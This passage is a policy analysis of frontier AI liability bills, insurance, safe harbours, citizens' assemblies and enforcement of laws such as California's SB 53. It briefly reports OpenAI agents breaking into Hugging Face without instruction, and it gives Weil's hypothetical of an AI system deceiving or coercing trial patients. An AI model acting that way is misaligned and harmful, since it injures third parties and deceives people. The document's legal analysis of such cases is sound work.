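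| Frontier AI Product Liability Act, a model bill | Developers, distributors and deployers that contributed to the harm | That the model was defective and caused the harm | Anyone who can sue under the state's product liability law |
| ARCH Act, a model bill | Every frontier developer that helped to build the model | That a frontier model caused catastrophic harm | Victims, alone or as a class; the state attorney general |
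| SAFE AI Act, a House discussion draft | The developer | That the model took an unintended action against a third party | Presumably that third party |

The *AI LEAD Act*, a U.S. Senate bill written by Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, would declare AI systems to be products, which would end the argument over whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. It defines a system's design to include "unexpected skills or behaviors", so a developer could not escape liability by saying that nobody designed the harmful ability. A claimant who alleges careless design would normally have to show that a reasonable alternative existed. The sponsors' summary, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, stresses that the bill prescribes no particular safety steps. Its endorsers include the American Association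 for Justice, whose members are trial lawyers and would bring many of the lawsuits. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027 unless it passes first.

The Future of Life Institute wrote the two model bills as templates for state legislatures. Its *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* makes the companies in the value chain *jointly and severally* liable, so a victim can collect the full amount from any of them, and the companies must then divide the cost among themselves. The Act lists factors for courts to consider when deciding whether a model was defective, such as whether a person could realistically have stopped it and whether the developer tested it thoroughly before release. If a developer fails to produce its test records and logs, it risks having the court infer that they would have counted against it.

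The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), or ARCH Act, goes further. It classes the development, training and release of frontier models as an abnormally dangerous activity, a category that carries strict liability and that courts have long applied to blasting with explosives. The act would apply only after 100 deaths, 500 substantial injuries or illnesses, more than $1 billion in property damage, or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Unlike the state frontier laws, it would add up separate deaths, injuries and losses over 12 months, so bad medical advice to hundreds of people in separate conversations could qualify. To meet the injury threshold in such a case, a victim would have to prove that 499 other people were also harmed.

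The draft SAFE AI Act would make developers liable when a model takes unintended actions against third parties. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls this regime ambitious. The draft also contains regulatory powers that don't depend on lawsuits. Its sponsors were still asking experts for comments in November, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026).

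#### The same accidents under different rules

Suppose again that Calder's chatbot missed a user's blood clot and the user wins $4 million. Calder's contract requires it to reimburse Ostrow, the model's developer, for anything Ostrow loses in court.

Both the AI LEAD Act and the product liability bill would restrict contracts like that. Under the product liability bill, the user could still collect all $4 million from Calder, but if a court found Ostrow 75 percent responsible, Calder could recover $3 million from Ostrow. Under the AI LEAD Act, Calder could usually leave the case if Ostrow was in court and able to pay. But that Act also makes a deployer liable for deliberately using a system contrary to its intended use. Ostrow might therefore describe its model's intended uses very narrowly while still selling it to health companies. A court could treat that as an unreasonable attempt to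 limit liability, though the Act isn't explicit about this.

The ARCH Act would not help this user unless hundreds of others were also hurt. The SAFE AI Act's rule probably wouldn't help her either, because she was the chatbot's user, not a third party.

The SAFE AI Act's rule fits the Hugging Face break-in much better, because nobody at OpenAI told its agents to attack another company. On a natural reading, the rule would not cover a criminal who asks a model to break into a hospital, because the criminal intended the result. The AI LEAD Act fits the Hugging Face break-in less well, because its test for a defect applies to the product "at the time of sale or distribution", and an unreleased model did most of the hacking.

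Other legislators have since addressed agents that attack outsiders. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Several senators from both parties want civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. The European Commission withdrew its AI Liability Directive in 2025, but *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for legislation and a dispute over who should be responsible for harm during testing.

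### Weil's damages for near-catastrophes

In his 2024 paper, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Touro University law professor Gabriel Weil proposed a way to make a company pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. He observes that a flaw capable of causing a disaster may cause smaller accidents first. In one of his examples, an AI system running a clinical trial can't find enough willing patients, so it deceives or coerces people into taking part, and the drug harms them. The patients can sue for their injuries. But a system that deceives people to reach its goal might have done something far worse, and ordinary damages would not reflect that risk.

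Weil would let the court add *punitive damages*, a payment on top of compensation. Courts normally reserve these for malicious or reckless conduct, but Weil would drop that condition and base the amount on the risk the developer took. If *p* is the chance of a catastrophe, *U* is the part of the loss the company could never pay, and *q* is the chance of a smaller accident from the same flaw, the punitive payment is:

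*p* × *U* ÷ *q*

For the $50 billion company, *U* is $950 billion. At a 1-in-1,000 chance, the company escapes an expected loss of $950 million. If the smaller accident has a 1-in-10 chance, the punitive damages for it are $9.5 billion, which is painful but affordable. The company now faces the full expected loss of $1 billion: $950 million in expected punitive damages and $50 million from possible bankruptcy. If the filter halves both risks, it cuts the company's expected loss by $500 million, so the company should buy it.

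The proposal fails when the smaller accident is unlikely. If its chance is only 1 in 100, the payment rises to $95 billion, which the company doesn't have. If a model behaved well until it was able to cause a disaster, there would be no smaller accident to sue over.

LawAI's commentary, which discusses California's vetoed SB 1047, likewise argues that developers should face consequences when a limited harm suggests that a catastrophe was reasonably likely. In its view, these consequences should not depend on whether the attorney general can find fault with a company's safety plan, so that developers focus on making systems safe rather than on ticking boxes.

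#### Objections from tort law

The US Constitution may not allow damages this large. In 2003 the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards more than nine times the victim's compensation would be lawful. If the patients in the drug trial received $10 million, Weil's payment would be 950 times as much. In 2007 the Court added that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company for harming people outside the case. Weil's supporters can point to a 1993 decision in which the Court upheld an award 526 times the compensation, partly because the scheme could have done much greater harm. A legislature could also authorise the payments, though the courts would still review their size.

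Estimating *p* is harder, because there is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to work out the odds. If one expert puts the chance at 1 in 1,000 and another at 1 in 100,000, the payment is either $9.5 billion or $95 million, and a jury has little basis for choosing. A developer can't plan sensibly around a penalty that uncertain. Large penalties would also give the developer a strong reason to settle quietly with the first victims.

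It is also uncertain whether AI development counts as abnormally dangerous. Under the usual American test, an activity must remain highly dangerous even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common use. Training a frontier model is rare, although using one is now an everyday activity. Courts would also have to accept that reasonable care can't make frontier models safe enough, which developers would dispute. A statute such as the ARCH Act would settle the question by declaring AI development abnormally dangerous.

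Bryan Choi, a law professor at Ohio State University, prefers negligence because it focuses on the people who build and manage the systems. In *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (2024), he argues that strict and product liability focus on the technology instead. The drawback of negligence is that a court must find out what those people did, and most of the evidence is inside the company.

### Compulsory insurance and the nuclear model

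If a developer had to insure itself against $500 billion in harm, the insurer would carry a risk the company can't. If the annual chance of that harm were 1 in 1,000, a fair premium would be $500 million a year. The $200 million filter would halve the premium, so the company would save a net $50 million by installing it. The insurer could also raise the premium if an inspection found a problem.

Nuclear power is the usual model. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, an American plant operator must buy $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country must contribute up to about $158 million for each of its reactors. The insurance and contributions together provide roughly $16 billion. The operators owe nothing beyond that, and Congress decides whether to provide more.

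The shared layer gives operators a reason to care about one another's safety. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the industry set up its own institute to inspect plants. Claims and legal costs from that accident came to about $71 million, well within the insurance. A larger accident could exceed the coverage limit. In 2016 Japan's government put the cost of Fukushima at about $190 billion, almost 12 times what the American system would cover.

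A similar pool for AI would have far fewer members. If six developers each pledged $5 billion, the pool would cover 3 percent of a $1 trillion loss. Private insurers couldn't cover the rest. The world's reinsurers, the companies that insure other insurers, had only about $700 billion of capital in 2025 for every kind of disaster. A government would have to take on the remaining risk, as the United States in effect does for nuclear power. It could charge developers for that protection, but it would have the same difficulty estimating the odds.

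#### What insurers have done

Insurers have mostly tried to limit their exposure to AI. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies. AIG said it had no plans at that time to use its exclusions. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American market, produced optional exclusions for generative AI that insurers could use from January 2026.

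Insurers' main worry is that one faulty model could cause thousands of losses on the same day. An insurer can insure 10,000 houses against fire because they rarely burn down at the same time. But 10,000 businesses may run the same model, and an update could break all their products at once.

Some insurers now offer cover for AI risks. In April 2025 the Canadian company Armilla began selling policies, backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London, for losses when an AI product performs worse than expected. AIUC, a start-up launched that July, combines insurance for AI agents with a safety standard and audits. These policies suit a business like Calder better than a company facing a possible catastrophe. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, or 0.03 percent of $1 trillion.

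A law that required frontier developers to carry $500 billion of insurance today would in effect ban frontier development, because nobody sells that much cover. Some campaigners might welcome a ban, but legislators should choose it openly. A smaller requirement, raised as the insurance market grows, would at least provide compensation for ordinary injuries and bring another set of inspectors into the companies.

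### Protection in return for good conduct

A liability safe harbour would work in the opposite direction, by protecting developers that behave well from lawsuits. The argument for it is that audits and disclosure are expensive, and juries judge with hindsight, so a company that has done everything the experts asked might still lose a ruinous case. If the law promised protection, more companies might agree to an audit, and customers and investors would know what legal risks they faced.

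Under the early version of California's SB 813, private bodies approved by the state would have certified models, and developers of certified models would have had a defence against claims for injury and property damage. The legislature removed this protection before it passed the bill. In Congress, Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act of 2025 would have given developers protection if they disclosed how they had trained and specified their models, according to VentureBeat. The bill concerned AI tools for professionals such as doctors and lawyers, who would have stayed responsible for their own decisions.

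Illinois's SB 3444 would have required much less of developers in return for protection from liability. Its main rule would have protected a frontier developer from liability for "critical harms" unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly (Illinois General Assembly, *Bill Status for SB 3444*, 2026). The developer would also have had to publish a safety protocol and transparency reports. According to BillTrack50, a developer could have met these conditions by agreeing to follow the European Union's safety requirements or by making a suitable agreement with a federal agency.

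OpenAI supported SB 3444, which PPC Land describes as a shift from opposing strict bills to promoting a permissive one. Anthropic backed a rival bill, SB 3261, that would have made developers liable when a model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress. Experts told Fortune (2026) that SB 3444 set a "very low" bar and was unlikely to pass. SB 3444 went to a Senate committee in February and appears to have gone no further. Illinois instead adopted an audit law, SB 315, which does not include SB 3444's liability protection. *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* (Zimmermann, 2026) reports that both companies endorsed SB 315 before it passed in May.

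Critics say safe harbours can protect bad conduct, and SB 3444 is an example. Suppose Ostrow publishes a good safety plan, an engineer forgets to switch on the biological filter for business customers, and a terrorist uses the model to kill 1,000 people. The bill would probably have protected Ostrow, because forgetting is careless but not reckless. The victims' families would have had to prove that someone at the company knew about the gap and ignored it. The protection would also have applied to the largest disasters, where developers already avoid paying most of the expected cost.

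Tying the protection to an audit would be an improvement only if the auditor is good. A developer that chooses its own auditor would have even more reason to pick a lenient one if a favourable report also blocked lawsuits.

The AI LEAD Act contains a more cautious version of the idea. If a product breaks an applicable safety law, the court must treat it as defective with respect to the risks that law addresses. If the product complies, the court may count this in the developer's favour but can still find a defect, which leaves an injured person free to show that the rules were not enough.

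A government can also replace lawsuits with guaranteed compensation. In the 1980s several American vaccine makers left the market because of legal claims. Congress responded in 1986 with a fund, financed by a small tax on each dose, that pays injured people without requiring them to prove fault. In exchange, victims had to give up much of their right to sue. SB 3444 would have taken away a legal claim without providing another source of payment.

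### Small companies and open models

Broad liability could be hardest on the companies with the least money. The AI LEAD Act has no size threshold, and its definition of an AI system includes "static" computational methods that help make decisions, so it could reach a two-person company selling a simple scheduling tool. According to Mondaq's summary, the bill would also cover AI components inside larger products. A developer worth $500 billion can afford to fight a weak claim for years, while a start-up might have to settle or close.

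The bill's rule on missing developers is especially dangerous for small deployers. If a court can't reach the developer, or the developer is insolvent, the deployer can be liable for everything the developer would have owed. A small American company that builds on a foreign laboratory's free model might have to pay for a flaw it could not have found. The bill requires foreign developers to appoint an American agent to receive court papers, but the agent does not have to pay the damages.

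The Future of Life Institute argues that its product liability bill would protect small businesses, and the ban on indemnity clauses would help companies like Calder. But the bill also exposes deployers to the full amount of a judgment. Its definition of a frontier developer includes anyone who "develops, maintains, or controls" a sufficiently capable model, even without a training run above 10²⁶ operations. A small company that maintains its own copy of an open model could therefore count as a manufacturer. The ARCH Act burdens such companies less, because it exempts independent deployers and universities and counts a company as a developer only if it has carried out a training run above the threshold.

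Developers that release their weights have a different objection. A company can't repair or switch off a model once it has published the weights, yet the ARCH Act would hold it strictly liable for five years for any reasonably foreseeable catastrophe involving the model or its descendants. An insurer would struggle to price that risk, because it couldn't know who was using the model or what they had changed. Many developers would probably respond to this liability by no longer releasing their most capable models. Academics would then lose the access that lets them test these models most freely, and small companies would depend more on a few large suppliers.

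Released weights that turned out to help terrorists would be a lasting danger. The ARCH Act's threshold is high enough that the rule does not cover the everyday mistakes of open models. A legislature could narrow the rule further by applying it only to models that give substantially more help with mass-casualty attacks than models already available. Developers would then have to test for that ability before release, when they can still decide to keep the weights private.

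## How can the public take part in decisions?

Ordinary people can influence frontier AI by commenting on draft rules, answering surveys, joining online discussions or serving in a *citizens' assembly*, a group chosen at random to study a question and recommend an answer. AI companies have run public consultations since 2022. A few led to small changes in the instructions a company gives its models, but the companies still made the final decisions. An assembly in Taiwan had more effect because the government took its proposals to the legislature.

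### Who decides now

| Decision | Who makes it now | What the public could add |
|---|---|---|
| How a model behaves | The developer's staff | Which values should guide the model |
| Whether to release it | The developer; in the United States, government testing before release is voluntary | What a model must show first |
| How much risk is acceptable | The developer, through the thresholds in its own safety framework | How much danger the benefits justify |
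| What the law requires | Legislators and regulators, with elected attorneys general enforcing some of it | Priorities, and objections to a draft |

In January 2026 Anthropic published a new "constitution", which sets out the values it trains its model Claude to follow. According to Hélène Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, a small internal team wrote it with input from the model and a few outside experts. Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, has advised OpenAI on public input.

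People outside the companies have most reason to dispute decisions about how much risk is acceptable. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in an interview that the world should "accept some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits. Austin (2026) objects in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* that nobody elected Altman to make that choice. That is true, but elected legislators have largely left the choice to the companies.

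### How each method works

In a *public comment* process, an agency publishes a draft rule, accepts written comments for a fixed period and then issues the final version. American federal agencies must respond to significant comments, and a court can strike down a rule if they don't. Anyone may comment, but companies and campaigners have the most time for it. They could also be over-represented in the working groups that will write California's audit standards. The number of comments is also weak evidence of public opinion. In 2021 New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments on a federal internet rule were fake.

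A *representative survey* reaches people who would never write to an agency, but the answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls. In September 2026, CBS News found that 55 percent of adults wanted AI companies to slow down or stop. A week later, Quinnipiac University found 77 percent, but its question included the phrase "until their safety can be evaluated", which makes caution sound temporary and reasonable.

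Surveys also measure opinions that people may not hold strongly. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports on a poll of 1,502 registered voters in which Democrats and Republicans agreed that the public should decide AI's future, yet AI came last among 13 issues they cared about. The poll's sponsor was a new organisation launched by Alex Bores, a politician the AI industry had campaigned against.

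*Online deliberation* gives people time to learn before they answer. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab uses a method called Deliberative Polling:

1. Organisers recruit a representative sample and ask everyone the same questions.
2. Participants read a briefing that outside advisers have checked for accuracy and balance.
3. They discuss the options in small groups and question experts.
4. They answer the original questions again.

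A control group answers the questions both times but doesn't join the discussions. If only the participants' opinions change, the discussions probably caused the change, rather than something in the news. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) used this design for a forum on AI glasses and other wearable devices.

A citizens' assembly usually lasts longer, and its members write their own proposals instead of choosing from a list. One Project's *How to Make AI* describes an assembly as having "real authority to set binding goals", though few assemblies have had that authority.

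### What the companies tried

In 2023 Anthropic asked about 1,000 American adults to help pick rules for a chatbot. The sample roughly matched the US population in age, gender, income and region, according to Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023). Participants used an online platform called Polis to vote on short rules or add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

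The researchers turned the most widely supported statements into a constitution and trained a model on it. About half of this constitution overlapped with Anthropic's own. The model showed less bias than one trained on Anthropic's constitution on nine traits, such as age and disability, and did about as well at language and mathematics. This suggests that public input does not have to make a model worse. Anthropic later added one of the public's principles, on respect for people with disabilities, to the constitution for Claude 3, but did not adopt the public's constitution as a whole.

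Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* acknowledged that a few developers set models' values with little opportunity for public input. How the company wrote its 2026 constitution suggests that this has changed little.

OpenAI ran a similar exercise on its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 requests to a chatbot, ranking four possible answers to each and explaining their choice. An OpenAI model then ranked the same answers according to the Spec, and its rankings matched the participants' about 80 percent of the time. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories.

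The 80 percent figure is weaker support for the Spec than it looks. OpenAI chose the requests, and it had trained the ranking model on data about human preferences, which may have made the two sets of rankings more similar.

OpenAI's researchers drafted changes to the Model Spec from the disagreements, and internal reviewers accepted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that the company revised its guidelines on political content. Participants never saw the draft changes, so nobody checked whether the drafts reflected what people had meant. OpenAI was less willing to change the Spec's highest-ranking rules. It published the data, so outsiders can look for objections the company missed.

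Neither exercise concerned whether to release a model. The closest attempt was a 2023 pilot with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, in which Americans ranked the AI risks that worried them most. OpenAI's *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence* describes the list as a way to inform model tests and release criteria. A ranking shows which risk to test for first, but not how much of that risk people would tolerate.

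Meta has held the largest discussions. Its 2022 forum on bullying in virtual reality involved nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries. A later forum on chatbots involved 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, according to *Science and Technology*, from Stanford's Center on Democracy, Development and the Rule of Law.

In November 2025, Meta joined Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash in a forum on AI agents, with 503 participants from the United States and India. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants were wary of agents in medicine and finance but more open to them if a person had to approve the final action. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) adds that people consistently wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent. Neither account names a product that a company changed as a result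 or mentions any duty for companies to respond to participants' views.

### Assemblies on AI in Switzerland and Taiwan

EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes how EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, selected members for the Swiss assembly of November 2025. The university invited 7,000 randomly chosen residents of French-speaking Switzerland to complete a questionnaire. Of these, 734 replied, and 177 of them were willing and able to attend for four days. The organisers drew 40 members from the volunteers, weighting the lottery so that the group would resemble the population in age, sex, education and political views.

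On the first day, the members agreed on rules for discussion, heard an introduction to AI and questioned two members of parliament. On the second day, they heard from more experts and voted on which issues mattered most. On the third day, they chose five issues and set objectives for each, and on the fourth they wrote and voted on their proposals.

The 20 proposals include a federal AI office, an independent body to audit ethical compliance, and a tax on companies whose AI causes lasting job losses. EPFL offers them as a "working basis" for political debate, so no authority has to respond to them.

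A larger European panel, which ended on 21 November 2026, had much the same status. About 150 people gave the European Commission 23 recommendations on protecting democracy, a subject that included technology. AiSeek's *Citizens’ panel delivers 23 recommendations on democratic resilience* (2026) reports that the recommendations will inform the Commission's work.

Taiwan's assembly had a clearer result. In 2024 fraudsters were using AI-generated videos of celebrities to advertise fake investments. The government texted 200,000 random numbers and selected 447 people to represent the population, according to Audrey Tang, then digital minister. They met online on 23 March, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Taiwan Deliberation on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity*. They talked in groups of ten, and an idea went forward only if the member proposing it persuaded the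 other nine. Tang reports that more than 85 percent were happy with the final package and the rest said they could live with it.

In July the legislature passed a law that fines platforms for failing to remove verifiably fake and misleading content, such as invented celebrity endorsements (Melbourne Asia Review's *How Taiwan is trying to defend its democracy from mis/disinformation*). Tang cites official figures showing that deepfake investment scams fell by more than 94 percent. The assembly was one of Tang's own projects, and the fall followed both the discussion and the law.

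No rule required Taiwan's legislature to act on the assembly's package, and a government that disliked it could have shelved it. The Ministry of Digital Affairs had said only that the citizens' views would be "important references" for policy. The assembly succeeded politically because it gave a ready-made package to a legislature in which, as Tang points out, no party had a majority.

### What makes advice binding

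Ireland went further in 2016, when its parliament set up an assembly of 99 citizens and a judge to consider several questions, including the country's near-total constitutional ban on abortion. The resolution that created the assembly required a parliamentary committee to examine the assembly's report. The government had to respond to each recommendation and, if it accepted one that needed a constitutional change, say when it would hold a referendum.

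The members of Ireland's Citizens' Assembly spent five weekends on abortion and heard from doctors, lawyers and campaigners. Sixty-four percent of the members who voted favoured allowing abortion without restriction as to reason. A parliamentary committee then recommended repealing the ban, and 66 percent of voters chose to repeal it in a referendum in May 2018.

This arrangement required the government to respond, but not to agree. After an earlier Irish convention recommended lowering the voting age to 16, the government promised a referendum on it but then dropped the idea. British Columbia prevented this in 2004 by committing in advance to a referendum on whatever voting system its assembly of 160 citizens proposed. Almost 58 percent of voters supported the proposal, but it failed because the government had set the threshold at 60 percent.

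An informal promise doesn't guarantee that a government will act on the public's proposals. In France, President Macron said he would pass on the proposals of a 2019 climate convention "without filter", but then rejected or weakened many of them. The convention's members later rated the government's use of their work 3.3 out of 10.

A binding link between public input and decisions needs a body with the power to act, a deadline, and a rule for what happens if that body refuses. None of the public exercises on AI had all three. An Irish parliamentary committee recommended a citizens' assembly on AI in June 2026, according to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Ireland could reuse its earlier rules for this assembly.

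Some proposals would give citizens power over the companies' own decisions. Tech Policy Press' *Earning a social license for transformative AI* suggests a council of 100 people who would train for three months, serve two-year terms and choose three constitutions for AI models from a pool of candidates. A proposal published by Democracy Without Borders would have a citizens' assembly join or replace the appointed members of OpenAI's board. Shareholders would probably resist both, and a company that accepted either voluntarily could later withdraw.

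### Can lay people judge technical questions?

The objection is strongest for questions that have a technical answer. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* argues that an assembly is a poor choice for diagnosing an incident, because diagnosis needs speed, specialist knowledge and sometimes dangerous information. It is well suited to deciding what risks society should bear, setting limits on emergency powers in advance, and reviewing afterwards whether officials respected those limits.

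Experience with electricity planning in Texas supports this division. State regulators required electricity companies to consult their customers, so in the late 1990s the companies held eight deliberative polls on how to generate power. The average share of participants willing to pay more for renewable energy rose from 52 to 84 percent, and the companies then invested in wind farms. Participants had to compare costs, pollution and reliability, but nobody asked them to check an engineer's calculations. The polls are therefore good evidence that lay people can weigh technical options once experts have explained them, but not that they can spot errors in the explanations.

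Whoever writes the briefing therefore has considerable influence. In Switzerland, a professor from the EPFL AI Center gave the introductory talk and was among the experts on the second day. One of the proposals is for lasting public funding for AI research, with EPFL as an example. The members rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, and they may well have reached the same view elsewhere. But people can't easily notice what a briefing leaves out, so a panel that includes the convenor's critics should approve the briefing.

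### Who is missing, and who benefits?

Only 2.5 percent of the people EPFL wrote to volunteered and were available. Graduates made up 44 percent of survey respondents but 49 percent of volunteers, while the share of people on the political right fell from 11 to 7 percent. The weighted lottery reduced the share of graduates to 37.5 percent, which was slightly too low, and raised the share of people on the right to 8 percent. A lottery can't correct for traits that nobody measured, such as confidence in speaking or an existing interest in AI. Paying members and covering childcare would help more, because these measures change who volunteers. Even an imperfect sample resembles the population far more closely than the people who now make these decisions do.

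Companies can also use a consultation as publicity. After the forum on AI agents, Cohere's chief AI officer said the results underscored "the importance of our key focus areas". A company that had learned nothing inconvenient would say the same. Essays in the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance* warn that people can take part through online platforms without influencing decisions unless an institution commits to the results. Companies could reasonably argue in 2023 that they needed to experiment before making a commitment, but that argument is less convincing after several years of pilots. A developer can answer the criticism by publishing every recommendation, including those it rejected, with its response to each.

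The hardest objection concerns who gets to take part, because a model released in California also affects people in Kenya. Anthropic's 2023 sample was entirely American, and about a third of OpenAI's participants lived in the United States. Landemore proposes a global process that would start with a consultation through the companies' own chatbots, move to online deliberation and end with national assemblies that feed into a global one. Anthropic has already used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries in one week.

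A consultation that reaches only chatbot users is not representative, however many people take part. Landemore also accepts that using AI models to summarise the answers may bias the summaries towards the models' own values. DemocracyNext, a nonprofit that promotes citizens' assemblies, objects that global exercises tend to produce broad advice that nobody can enforce.

*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore 2026, written with Tang) gives another reason to try a global assembly. Evaluators who judge a company against thresholds it chose can't reassure its rivals, let alone a rival government. A global assembly might be more credible, though China and the United States would both have to trust how its members were chosen. In the meantime, a national assembly can legitimately advise on what its own country's law should allow, and it can hear evidence from people abroad before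 it decides.

### A procedure for setting a release threshold

Suppose a state wants public input on how reliable a biological filter must be before a large developer releases a model. Convening a public assembly before every release would be too slow, so the assembly would set one threshold for all releases and review it every two years.

| When | What happens |
|---|---|
| January | The state regulator convenes the assembly, publishes the question and hires an independent organiser, using a levy on large developers |
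| February | The organiser sends 17,500 letters and draws 100 paid members from the volunteers |
| March | A board of developers, critics and biosecurity specialists approves the briefing |
| April and May | Members meet for four weekends, question experts and vote |
| 30 June | The assembly publishes its recommendations, the votes and any minority view |
| 31 August | The regulator accepts, amends or rejects each recommendation, with written reasons |
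| September and October | The public comments on the draft rule |
| 1 January | The rule takes effect, and the members reconvene to assess the response |

The number of letters assumes that people volunteer at the same rate as in Switzerland, where EPFL sent 175 letters for each seat. DemocracyNext's *Assembling an Assembly Guide* covers the practical work, such as budgeting and framing the question.

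Members would see what the filter is for, how auditors test it, how often filters have failed, what a failure could lead to, and what useful research a stricter filter would block. They would not see the dangerous requests themselves. Regulatory staff who had read the full record would certify that nothing they withheld contradicted the briefing.

Experts would also explain what each possible threshold means. The filter made by Ostrow, the invented developer, let through 2 of 100 dangerous requests. If members wanted 95 percent confidence that fewer than 1 in 100 would get through, an auditor would have to try 299 randomly chosen dangerous requests without a failure. An attacker can keep trying until a request gets through, so members might prefer a limit on what a skilled team can achieve in a week. Members would have to weigh the risks to choose between these standards, and auditors could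 then work out how to test the chosen one.

If the regulator rejected the threshold, the legislature would have to hold a recorded vote on it within 60 days. Once the rule was in force, a developer would state in each transparency report whether its model had met the threshold and who had checked. The developer could not release a model that did not meet the threshold unless the regulator granted an exception and published the reasons.

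A company could try most of this without a new law. It could ask an independent organiser to run the assembly, promise a written answer within 60 days, and put the resulting threshold in its safety framework. California's SB 53 would then require a large developer to follow that threshold, though only until the company rewrote its framework.

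## Can the rules be enforced?

Public officials can enforce the frontier laws, but the American fines are tiny compared with what the largest developers earn, and each company writes many of its own rules. The first public allegation that a company had broken California's SB 53, in February 2026, became a dispute over what OpenAI had meant by its own safety framework. When California sued OpenAI in November, it relied on much older laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. Congress is considering bills that would let the federal government block a dangerous model. No state frontier law gives a regulator that power.

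### Who can punish a company

Under SB 53, only California's attorney general can seek a fine, and only from a large developer. The attorney general has to sue and convince a court that the company failed to publish or file a required document, made a false statement that the law prohibits, failed to report an incident or broke its own framework. A smaller frontier developer must also publish a basic transparency report, but the law sets no fine for failing to do so.

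| Law | Who can seek or impose a fine | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | The state attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | The state attorney general | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Illinois SB 315 (from 2027) | The state attorney general | The same as New York |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | The European Commission, which acts through its AI Office | 3 percent of worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher |

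Only the attorney general can enforce the Illinois law, as Latham & Watkins note, and none of the three state laws gives injured people a general right to sue. The main exception in California is for covered employees, who can go to court if a developer punishes them for a protected disclosure.

Another Illinois law, the 2008 statute on biometric data, shows what private lawsuits can add. It lets individuals claim $1,000 to $5,000 per violation, and Facebook paid $650 million in 2021 to settle one case over face recognition. Businesses complain that people can sue under it over paperwork errors that hurt nobody. Letting only one official seek fines avoids such suits, but nobody else can seek them if that official is short of staff or reluctant to confront a large local employer.

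The European Commission has had wider powers since August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself or through appointed experts, and require a company to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. A company that refuses access or supplies misleading information risks a fine for that alone, whereas SB 53 has no separate fine for refusing to answer an investigator's questions.

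### Eight minutes of revenue

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (2026). That is about $128,000 a minute, so California's maximum fine for one violation equals about eight minutes of revenue, and the $3 million maximum for a repeat violation in New York or Illinois equals about 23 minutes.

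Four quarters at that level would bring in $68 billion. A European fine of 3 percent would be about $2 billion, or 11 days of revenue. But the Commission has to base the fine on the previous year's turnover, which favours a fast-growing company. Anthropic's revenue in the same quarter of 2025 was $1.4 billion. Four quarters at that level would limit the fine to about $168 million, still 168 times California's maximum.

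Suppose that finishing a safety test properly would delay a new model by a week and cost Anthropic only 1 percent of that week's revenue, or about $13 million. If the company instead released the model on time and broke its framework once, it would risk at most $1 million in California, and only if the attorney general found out and won.

The total could be higher, because the $1 million limit applies to each violation and SB 53 has no rule for counting violations. Suppose Ostrow, the invented developer whose filter is off for business customers, repeats its false claim about the filter in a transparency report, a framework and a blog post. A court might find one violation or three. A proven breach could also scare off customers and help injured people show negligence. Once a developer sells shares to the public, investors who lose money because of a misleading safety statement can sue under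 securities law, which has no $1 million limit.

Higher fines would strengthen the law only if the law also set a minimum standard. Without one, a $1 billion fine would mainly give companies a reason to promise less.

### The first test of SB 53

OpenAI released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in early February 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the model was the first to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity in the Preparedness Framework, the company's safety framework. The category covers models that could help someone do significant harm by hacking.

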